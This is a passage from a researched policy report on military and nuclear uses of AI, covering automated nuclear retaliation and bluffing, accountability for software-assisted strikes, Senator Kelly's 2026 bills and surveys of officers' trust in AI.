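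The theory is that automation makes the threat more believable, which makes people more willing to back down. Both effects appeared clearly only in the first survey, which had the strongest wording and told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second survey left out that sentence, and the public still found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable.

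Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would be an easier excuse to give voters. Either explanation is possible, but the MPs also saw both versions side by side, which made the difference obvious, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

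By the arithmetic above, a chance of just over 1 per cent should be enough to make a state give in, far below the 39 per cent. If war still counts as a loss of 1,000, standing firm at 39 per cent makes sense only if abandoning Estonia counts as a loss of at least 390. Some MPs may value NATO's promise to defend its members that highly, and Russia's use of a single weapon need not lead to all-out war. In the first public survey, 42 to 47 per cent of people supported crossing the line despite the threat.

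Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and admit that the results were somewhat inconsistent. They do not recommend automated launch. They had also expected such a threat to hurt Russia in the longer term by increasing British support for military spending and for keeping nuclear weapons, but the first survey found no significant change in either. Support for disarmament was already low, which left little room for it to fall.

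### The incentive to bluff

People in the experiment were told that the machine existed and was switched on, but a real government would have to work this out for itself. No state is likely to show an enemy the system's source code, and a state may be tempted to claim falsely that it has such a system if the claim is useful.

The same invented figures can illustrate the temptation to automate. Suppose the threatened state gives in to an ordinary threat 40 per cent of the time and to an automated one 49 per cent of the time. A nine-point shift among MPs would not necessarily change a government's likelihood of giving in by as much. The threatening state gains 10 if the other side gives in and loses 1,000 in a war.

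| Type of threat | Expected result for the threatening state |
|---|---|
| Ordinary threat that the leader will not carry out | 0.40 × 10 = 4 |
| False claim to have an automated system | 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 |
| Real system that always fires if the other side stands firm | 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1,000 ≈ −505 |

The real system would do better than the ordinary threat only if the other side gave in more than 99.4 per cent of the time. A system with a 2 per cent chance of firing would be a better choice, because 2 per cent is still above the 1 per cent threshold, but the other side would have to give in more than 80 per cent of the time. These calculations leave out launches by mistake.

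Bluffing therefore looks much better than building the system. But the other side can make the same calculation and conclude that the claim is probably false. Schwartz and Horowitz think some claims would still be believable, for instance from a leader who was losing a war or was known to distrust his own army. A public announcement would also put the leader's reputation at stake, and spies might find out the truth. The claim doesn't have to be completely convincing, since in the example above a 3 per cent chance that the system is real and will fire is enough.

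### Would leaders hand over the decision?

Some analysts think no leader would ever automate nuclear retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes this case for both democracies and dictatorships. An elected president who would not let software choose a Supreme Court judge would be very unlikely to let it start a nuclear war. Voters would object too, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorise a launch.

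According to the article, armed forces also have little practical need for AI here, because nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. This is limited evidence, since a government would be unlikely to advertise a secret launch system.

Leaders seem to take this decision seriously. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button and checked with his defence minister that it was "definitely an exercise", according to a Soviet general quoted in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

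The argument is convincing for a system like the one in the Estonia scenario, where a leader gives up control while still alive and able to command. It is weaker for a dead hand, because a leader gives up very little by arranging what will happen after his death. The Soviet leadership, which rarely shared power, made such an arrangement. But it kept officers in the bunker, which suggests that even a government with a strong fear of decapitation was unwilling to automate retaliation fully.

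Wargames offer some evidence that people under pressure would go further. In many crisis games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming specialist, players who feared losing control of their nuclear forces wanted to automate nuclear launch completely, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. The games are short and stressful, players rarely explained how the automation would work, and a real government might not have time to build it during a crisis. But the games still cast doubt on the claim that nobody would want full automation.

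### Why some states might be more tempted

Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, thinks automation might make sense for Russia but not for the United States, mainly because of a difference in trust. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with him and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, he says American commanders are confident that their officers would carry out a president's order. The United States has also planned extensively for an attack on its leadership, so he thinks automating the chain of command would add a lot of risk for little benefit. He says Russian leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons and have a less professional military.

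Distrust of subordinates makes authoritarian leaders reluctant to share authority with a machine, but it also gives them a reason to prefer a machine to an officer who might refuse an order. This complicates the claim that they would never delegate.

McGuire objects to delegating only the decision to use nuclear weapons first, which he thinks a person must make. After that, he expects leaders to delegate decisions, and AI might make some of them, including decisions to use more nuclear weapons.

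Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to be most tempting for states that fear decapitation, and Russia still does. CNA's *The Shooting Party* (2025) reports that Russian strategists worry about precise conventional weapons that could hit anywhere in the world within an hour, and about a massed American attack on Russia's command systems and nuclear forces. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes similar long-standing concerns about whether Russia's nuclear forces would survive.

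The United States can wait partly because many of its weapons are on submarines. Vaddi thinks AI is not close to making submarines easy to find. McGuire doubts that the United States can count on hiding them even for the next five to ten years. He would keep building them, but if he is right, a future president would have more reason to consider the kind of system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

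## Who answers for a decision that a machine shaped?

If the officers in the Perimeter bunker had launched because of a faulty sensor, it would be hard to say how much they were to blame. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of an officer who approves targets from a software-generated list.

### Four kinds of accountability

When people ask who is accountable for a strike, they may mean any of four things, and each depends in a different way on what someone knew or intended.

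| Kind | Who answers | What they must have known or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | The person who carried out or ordered the attack | Usually both intent and knowledge, such as knowing that the people in the building were civilians |
| Command responsibility | A commander whose subordinates committed a crime | That the commander knew or should have known of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it |
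| State responsibility | The state whose forces broke the law | Generally nothing about any individual's state of mind |
| Professional or political answerability | Officers, officials and elected leaders | Nothing fixed, since carelessness or bad judgement can be enough |

The first two rows follow the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Israel has joined. Under the statute, an honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the person lacked the necessary intent or knowledge. Some international judges have required less for a conviction. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, it held that recklessness was enough but negligence was not. An officer who believes a wrong assessment in good faith has therefore probably committed no war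 crime, whether the assessment came from a colleague or a program.

Command responsibility is of limited help here because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit one, and if everyone under the commander made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

A state answers for everything its armed forces do, so a claim against it doesn't require proof of what a particular officer was thinking. But the victims still have to show that the state broke a rule, and few courts can hear such a claim without the state's consent. The most relevant rule requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a study of military decision-support systems, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, and wrote in its comments on the study that an attacker who relies solely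 on one system's output to judge whether a target is lawful is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

Professional answerability is the most flexible kind. It was at issue when General Crist and Admiral Crowe disagreed over whether to censure an officer of the Vincennes, and neither needed to prove that the officer meant harm. It overlaps with criminal law, since US military law makes dereliction of duty a crime even when the cause is neglect.

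A mistake that began with software is most likely to lead to a claim against the state or to professional discipline, because neither requires proof that somebody knew the truth.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines could leave nobody to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), written when the US Army planned to have a "robot army" ready by 2012, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately, and for its own reasons, bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

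Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each. The designers built the machine to make its own choices, so they cannot fairly answer for what it chose. The machine cannot answer because nobody can punish it. That leaves the officer who ordered its use. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's objection that such officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". He also holds that a war can be just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that sending such weapons to war would be unethical.

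In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke replies that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. On this view, a general who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded city can answer for sending it there. Sparrow could respond that the general would then be answering for recklessness, and that a more careful general might be blameless even if the weapon massacred people.

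Sparrow's condition for a just war, that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, is very demanding. Artillery shells sometimes go astray and kill civilians without anyone being at fault, and few people conclude that artillery is unethical. His argument therefore depends on the machine being more like a soldier than a shell, making its own choices for which someone must answer.

It is fair to blame people for what they did only if they controlled it and knew, or could have found out, what they were doing. A person who approves a recommendation from decision-support software usually has the control that Sparrow's officer lacked, because they can refuse it, but they may lack the knowledge.

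But ignorance alone doesn't create a responsibility gap. If a pilot bombs the wrong house because an analyst misread a photograph, investigators look for the analyst's mistake. If software misread the photograph, they can still look for the people who chose the software, tested it, supplied its data and decided how long officers had to check it. Each of these people, though, may have contributed only a little and have a reasonable excuse. This difficulty is much older than AI, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands.

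### The moral crumple zone

With so many people involved, the blame may land on whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish studied high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. She found that people could wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over the system's behaviour. Elish compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

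A newspaper column on the blog Memex applies her term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber car. Pilots are the closest parallel to an officer approving targets. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), software flies a modern airliner for most of the journey, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, and courts have consistently upheld this.

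Requiring a person to approve each strike could solve the problem Sparrow describes, where no one can fairly be held responsible, but cause the one Elish describes, where a person is blamed for a system they barely controlled. An army could always name someone who made the decision, even if that person had 20 seconds and no way to detect the error.

Elish's cases show that an operator can absorb the blame, but not how often this happens, since she chose accidents that had attracted attention. The Vincennes is a partial counterexample. The air defence officer was well placed to absorb the blame, but his superiors withdrew the censure, and the crew's commanders did not take the blame instead. In armed forces, it may be more likely that nobody is punished.

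The idea can also become an excuse. An officer who approved a strike without looking at a clear photograph, despite having ten minutes and the authority to refuse, was careless. The term fits only if the officer could not have found the error, or had no real chance to act on it.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that AI will leave people responsible for mistakes but make them feel less responsible, which could make them more willing to use force. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking officers to judge the same strike with and without a machine's recommendation.

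### A hypothetical strike on a printing works

Suppose a militia used a building as its headquarters until three years ago, when a printing firm moved in. The army's targeting database still lists it as a headquarters. Somebody last confirmed the entry four years ago, although army rules call for a check every two years.

The army's software recommends the building as a target with a confidence score of 91 per cent. It would once have displayed a warning about the old entry, but the vendor removed such warnings in an update two weeks earlier because users found them annoying. An analyst spends six minutes on the recommendation and passes it on. The commander approves it that morning along with 39 others, and the strike kills 14 print workers.

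| Who | What they could be asked to answer for | What record would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Missing the error | What the screen showed, which images the analyst opened, and for how long |
| Commander | Approving so many targets so quickly | Orders about pace, known error rates, and any warnings from the staff |
| Data owner (the office that maintains the database) | Skipping the two-year check | The history of the entry, and any requests for more staff |
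| Vendor | Removing the warning | The software versions, test results, and messages with the army about the update |
| State | Failing to take feasible precautions, and compensating the families | All of these, plus the legal review of the system and the rules for its use |

The analyst thought the building was a headquarters, so a criminal conviction is very unlikely. Discipline would be reasonable if the system offered a recent photograph showing the firm's sign and the analyst never opened it. If nothing on the screen could have revealed the mistake, punishing the analyst would be an example of Elish's crumple zone.

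The commander had no reason to suspect this building in particular. But suppose that the commander had seen tests in which one recommendation in ten was wrong, and that the six-minute checks caught none of the errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 targets were correct is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. The commander could be almost certain that at least one target was wrong, but would not know which.

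It is unclear whether a court would treat a commander's awareness that a machine-made list contains errors as knowledge. If it did, most commanders in most wars would be guilty, because lists made by people contain errors too. A better test is whether the commander could easily have removed many of the errors, for example by allowing another hour. The reports about Lavender raise the same issue.

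The data owner may be the most clearly at fault, but may also have the best excuse. If the database has 30,000 entries and each check takes two hours, checking every entry once every two years takes 30,000 hours of work per year, or about 18 full-time staff. An office with six staff could not do it. Whoever set the office's budget would then share responsibility for the failure, though that person may never have heard of the building.

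Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, made a similar point about the school in Minab, writing that people failed to update a database and others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) quote him in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. On this view, a database error that did little harm when analysts worked slowly becomes much more dangerous when software can turn old entries into targets within minutes.

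The vendor's responsibility depends on who asked for the update. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it could not try the vendor. American courts also give contractors a defence if they followed the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. If an official had asked the vendor to remove the warnings, the official would bear more responsibility.

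Congress could ask the company for its records, but that may have become harder. In November 2026, Donald Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with it on those requests, according to a news item carried alongside Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. Contractors can presumably still answer, but the White House will know what Congress is asking about.

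The state cannot avoid answering for the decision by blaming any of the others, because it chose the software, the staffing and the pace. It might still pay the families without admitting fault, as the United States has often done after strikes. The families might then never learn why the army attacked a printing works.

### The law still applies, but can anyone prove a case?

Defenders of wider use can reply that none of this requires new law. The ICRC, which is cautious about these systems, agrees with them about where responsibility lies, saying that individuals and their commanders must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot transfer that responsibility to a computer program. Blaming the software is not a legal defence, any more than blaming a faulty map is. The legal test is whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on the software or the map.

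This is right about who is responsible, but it may not help anyone prove a case. The ICRC itself says that how these systems work and how people use them may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. Suppose the log of the hypothetical strike recorded only that the analyst clicked "approve" at 9:14. Investigators could not tell whether the photograph of the sign had been on the screen, so they could not tell whether the analyst had been careless.

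Reconstructing the machine's part in a decision may be even harder. If the vendor had since updated the software, investigators could not wait for the fault to recur, as NORAD did in June 1980. Even without an update, a large language model can give different answers to the same question.

Missing records and unexplained reasoning need different solutions, though critics often treat them as one problem. To judge the analyst, investigators need to know what was on the screen and how much time the analyst had. They can do this without knowing why a neural network produced a score of 91 per cent, much as courts can judge a witness without examining the witness's brain.

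The software's inner workings matter more for judging the vendor and the data owner. Even there, a good record could partly replace an explanation. If the army had kept the exact version of the software and its inputs, engineers could rerun it without the old database entry. If the score then fell from 91 to 30 per cent, that would be strong evidence that the entry caused the mistake.

Software could even improve accountability. A conversation in a headquarters often leaves no trace, whereas a computer can log every image an officer opens. But the army would own the log and could classify it, even though its own conduct is under suspicion. Outsiders might never see the log, as with the records on Lavender and Minab.

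Holding someone accountable afterward is much less useful with nuclear weapons. If a president launched missiles because of a false warning, there might be no court left to hear the case. Governments would have to rely on investigating near misses, as American officials did after the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, and investigators would also need records.

### Senator Kelly's two bills

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Navy combat pilot, introduced two bills on 4 June 2026 that address parts of this problem. According to his office's announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, the bills would preserve human judgement, accountability and skills.

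The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* covers autonomous weapons and any other "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon uses. The bill does not define that phrase, which is probably broad enough to include targeting software. It would require each system, as far as practicable, to keep records of the data behind target selection, the "decision logic" and the operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. Those records would cover much of what investigators would need after the strike on the printing works.

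The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the *ability* of a commander or operator to understand a system, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure it complies with the law. It names no accountable person and creates no new offence, so despite its title, it would not determine who is to blame. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would block the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. The original bill was weaker than that, since it required supervision and a way to intervene only "when appropriate given system design".

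Its strictest safeguard also would not apply to the hypothetical strike, because it covers only weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision. The Pentagon's testing director would have to certify certain weapons of this kind and have them retested after any significant software update, but an update that removed a warning from a decision-support system would not need certification.

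The bill would also create a central database of failures and near misses, including cases in which software selected the wrong target but nobody attacked it. It would follow the model of aviation safety reporting, which depends on people being able to admit mistakes without much fear of punishment. The database could help the Pentagon find a flaw like the missing warning before anyone died, but it would be less useful for deciding whom to punish. Congress would learn of its findings in classified briefings.

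The *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, comes closer to specifying who must answer. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets as well as attack them. The Debrief reports that the Pentagon would have to designate accountable commanders for any engagement with such weapons. Like Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal for a named person, this risks leaving a commander to take the blame for a machine's error that they had no real chance to check.

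Kelly's other bill, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, or WARP Act, has a Republican co-sponsor, Tom Cotton. It would require the Pentagon to study whether people who use AI, including decision-support tools, lose important skills. Researchers would measure performance before people started using AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They would also look for overreliance on AI and misplaced confidence in its output.

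The study would come close to the direct test of lost skill that the evidence so far lacks. It would create no liability, but its results could affect what is fair to expect of an analyst. If a year of using such software left most analysts unable to recognise a mistake, it would be harder to blame one of them for missing it. The first report might contain little, though, because it would be due a year after the bill became law and the study could start as late as August 2027. If the bill became law in December 2026, the researchers might have only four months before the report was due.

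Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the WARP Act had not advanced on its own, according to BillTrack50's *WARP Act of 2026* (2026). But in June the committee put parts of both into its version of the annual defence bill. Senator Kelly's office (2026) counts this as a success for him. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, gives him somewhat less credit and writes that the section on autonomous weapons mostly follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons but includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee approved the defence bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost and the war with Iran.

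Senate Democrats then blocked that version in July because of the war, and the House passed its own a week later, 216 to 212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House committee's version was less specific about AI and left more to the Pentagon, according to Liang. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, Defense Daily reported in *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

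## How widely is the unease shared among military professionals?

The military backgrounds of critics such as Kelly and Shanahan do not show what most officers think. Researchers have begun to ask officers directly, usually in small surveys.

### American officers' trust in AI

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment that Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran in October 2023. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses from officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces will draw future generals and admirals.

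Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI system that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the system's job, its accuracy, how much people controlled it, how many civilians died and which other countries had it. The officers rated their trust in each system from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. Each average below covers every description with that feature.

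| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Collects intelligence | 0.68 |
| Protects troops | 0.66 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Shares control with a person | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, and some of their comments support him. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". But on average they leaned towards trust. Even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale. That score covers fairly harmless jobs such as relaying messages, and trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. In the table, only the highest civilian death toll brought the average below the midpoint. The officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI that shared control with a person, so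 they did not simply want as much human control as possible.

International regulation also raised officers' trust in military AI by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. Officers who wanted Congress to approve military AI seemed to trust it more, though the evidence for this was weaker. Lushenko suggests that such approval may shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

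Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but the officers were rating a new technology that the Army was using in a war already under way. None of the descriptions involved nuclear weapons or judging whether an attack was real. He argues that officers apply similar standards at every level of war, though he accepts that other scholars may disagree. He also used a convenience sample and warns against applying the results to the whole military.

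In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust. They might do so because the enemy has a similar system or a superior wants it, and a survey that measured only approval would miss their distrust.

Younger people may be less wary. In November 2023 Lushenko ran the same experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested in 2025 followed bad advice less often than the public did. That experiment recorded how cadets acted on advice, while Lushenko asked how they felt about a system, so the findings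 are compatible: a cadet could express trust in AI and still reject a wrong answer about an aircraft's wings.

### Finnish and British officers

Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. The respondents had typically served for ten to fifteen years, and 69 per cent of those invited took part.

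Many of the officers opposed letting AI give orders to soldiers on its own, even in a limited operation, mainly because they thought a person should answer for lethal force. Some would let it give orders to other machines. The officers were much more open to letting AI assess the battlefield by producing a picture of it. Some thought this picture would often be better than one made by people. Others would rely on it only if engineers had tested the system thoroughly, it had proved itself in practice and users could understand how it worked.

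Answers about the third use changed over time. In the autumn of 2025, most officers opposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring, and wanted armies to use it as widely as possible. They argued that limits would give the advantage to the enemy, which for Finland means Russia.

The survey's wording probably made acceptance easier. Officers had to assume that each use was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two common reasons to object. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers want a human on the loop, who can stop the machine. But some officers whose comments they describe wanted much more control than that, with a human in the loop who approves every strike.

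British evidence is less precise but suggests a similar pattern. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and people who lead the adoption of AI. It finds that AI could give a clearer view of the battlefield and speed up adaptation, but it also identifies concerns about technical limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies. Lushenko also cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed much the same factors as the American officers in his own research.

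### A survey of national security practitioners

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked a wider group about nuclear weapons. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 111 people, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The table shows the share who supported each limit on AI.

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| A human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
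| AI must not control nuclear command, control and communications by itself | 89% |
| No autonomous military action | 70% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |

Agreement is nearly unanimous on nuclear launch but much weaker on conventional weapons. The last two figures are hard to reconcile with the 70 per cent, since killing without authorisation is surely a kind of autonomous military action. Respondents may have read "autonomous" differently in different questions.

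The group named decision support as one of the biggest military opportunities of AI, and decision cycles that become too fast for human command as the top military risk. The same software can produce both results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) also reports the views of 42 specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. When they ranked the risks to nuclear weapon systems, 62 per cent put faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure.

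The 111 respondents included civilian officials, academics and technical experts, so this was not a survey of officers alone. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work, and Shanahan co-wrote the foreword. Neither fact makes the answers wrong, but people already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer more than 70 questions about it.

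### Counting articles with a chatbot

Lin begins *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* with a literature search. On 26 February 2025, he used the chatbot Perplexity to find works published since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons. It returned several hundred results, and he judged the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems to be "predominantly negative". The main fears were damage to strategic stability and accidental or inadvertent escalation.

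Lin left out articles by American military personnel and articles describing their views, so his finding cannot show what American officers think, although critics could easily quote it that way. He also left out uses of AI in arms control and verification, where the tone might have been more hopeful. He does not say how many articles were negative or what rule he used to classify them. The search would also be hard to repeat, because a chatbot may return different results the next day.

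Even a perfect count of articles would measure only what people choose to publish. If 100 of 1,000 analysts were worried, and one in five of them wrote an article while one in a hundred of the others did, 20 of the 29 articles would be negative. That is about 69 per cent of the literature, though only 10 per cent of the analysts were worried. Lin thinks the fears have some basis but cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss.

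### Chinese, Russian and Pakistani views

American commentators sometimes assume that America's rivals have no such doubts. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* claims in a photo caption that China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing humans with AI.

The unease appears to extend to China. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarises CSET researcher Sam Bresnick's review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, which found that many Chinese defence experts feared AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation in a conventional war, and possibly a nuclear one. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) drew on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, whose writers included officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence engineers and academics. According to CSET, the Chinese writers also saw AI as a chance to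 catch up with the United States or overtake it, and many worried that the PLA was behind.

These articles appeared before large language models came into wide use. "Many" could mean a third of the authors or most of them. The articles also give limited insight into official policy. Chinese officers publish under censorship, so an article that warns of escalation has passed the censors but may not reflect the leadership's view. Authors who say the PLA is behind may say so simply because they want a bigger budget.

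Procurement records are a useful check because they show what an army is trying to buy. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a rapid Chinese push to bring AI into the armed forces, and the same researchers have studied thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that such documents show sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets. China's experts may well be uneasy, but that has not stopped the PLA from buying. The records cannot show how much authority the PLA will give the software.

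Russian military opinion is harder to judge. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 investigation by three news organisations, which described a proposal to trade Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone now in use has already benefited. This is evidence that Moscow wants more AI, but officers can doubt a technology their government is buying, as the American surveys show. Russian strategists have long feared an attack on their command system, which could make them want faster warning software or fear American software that finds their missiles.

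Concern also extends beyond the three largest nuclear powers. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by the Pakistani analysts Nazir and Imtiaz, argues that India and Pakistan have especially little room for error. An Indian officer claimed that an AI targeting system used in the fighting of May 2025 was 94 per cent accurate, and they respond that about one strike in 17 could be wrong. That follows only if the 94 per cent is a share of strikes, which is not clear from the officer's claim. They report that Pakistan has warned the UN General Assembly about AI in nuclear weapon systems. By their account, India has adopted AI faster than it admits, so Pakistan has a self-interested reason for restraint as well as a principled one.

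### The military case for wider use

Serving commanders rarely argue for handing decisions to machines. Admiral Cooper and General Cotton have both said that people will make the final decisions. They argue that people make better decisions when software sorts the information.

The gains can be large. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the Iran campaign, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Critics should take these gains seriously because they can leave armies with more people to check the results. A force that replaced 2,000 people with 20 could assign another 200 to check targets against independent sources and still need only about a ninth of the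 original staff.

Officers from the US Air Force and Space Force make a similar case for nuclear command, control and communications. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, they think AI could speed up decisions, help orders arrive quickly and securely, and assist with intelligence, maintenance and logistics. They say a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons and promise that humans will be in the loop "or at least on the loop", though the second is a much weaker promise than the first.

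In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation proposes using AI to predict how an enemy would react. He imagines asking a model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several, and people would choose the targets. Peters concludes that if models can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

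That conclusion is reasonable if the condition holds, but nobody could easily check whether it does. Peters's invented forecast gives a 12 per cent chance of nuclear use. Even if the United States destroyed ten such bases and China never used a nuclear weapon, the forecast could still be right, because a 12 per cent risk per strike would produce that result about 28 per cent of the time (0.88^10 ≈ 0.28). Peters could fairly reply that planners already make guesses about China's reactions that are just as hard to test. A model might at least make them write down their assumptions, but, as with the KGB's computer model, there is a danger that a guess looks more objective when it is given as a number.

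### Ford's two answers

Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's arms control work in 2020, supports some uses of AI that worry the critics and opposes others. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, compares AI with the present system, in which a president under attack would have a few minutes and a short list of prepared options. If he wanted to spare a city or add a target, software could work out the consequences in time, which his staff could hardly do. Ford thinks this would leave more room for moral judgement.

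This is a stronger argument than a general appeal to speed, because it concerns a decision that people now make badly for lack of time. But it assumes the attack is real. A president with better options for retaliation would still need to know whether to retaliate, and tailoring the options would use up some of the minutes available for finding out.

Ford goes further than most supporters in one extreme case. Once an all-out nuclear war has begun, a state might try to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before they can be fired. He regards that as a largely mechanical task and sees "some logic in fully autonomous AI nuclear warfighting" at that point. He admits that this would violate the position Biden and Xi took in 2024.

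Ford is much more worried about AI in conventional war between nuclear powers. Their leaders have to win battles while avoiding nuclear escalation, and the two aims can conflict. Software good at winning battles might recommend destroying a command centre that also controls the enemy's nuclear forces. Ford doubts that anyone could automate the task of avoiding escalation, because it depends on the fears and values of particular leaders, and because the same strike may seem more threatening on one day than on another.

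### The argument from competition

Many of the Finnish officers were persuaded by the argument that an army that refuses AI will lose to one that uses it. Suppose two armies hunt each other's missile launchers, which move every half hour. One army needs an hour to find and strike a launcher, and the other needs ten minutes. The slower army will usually hit empty ground while losing its own launchers. Its caution may lead to more deaths than it prevents, and if it loses the war, its rules for protecting civilians will no longer protect anyone. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority".

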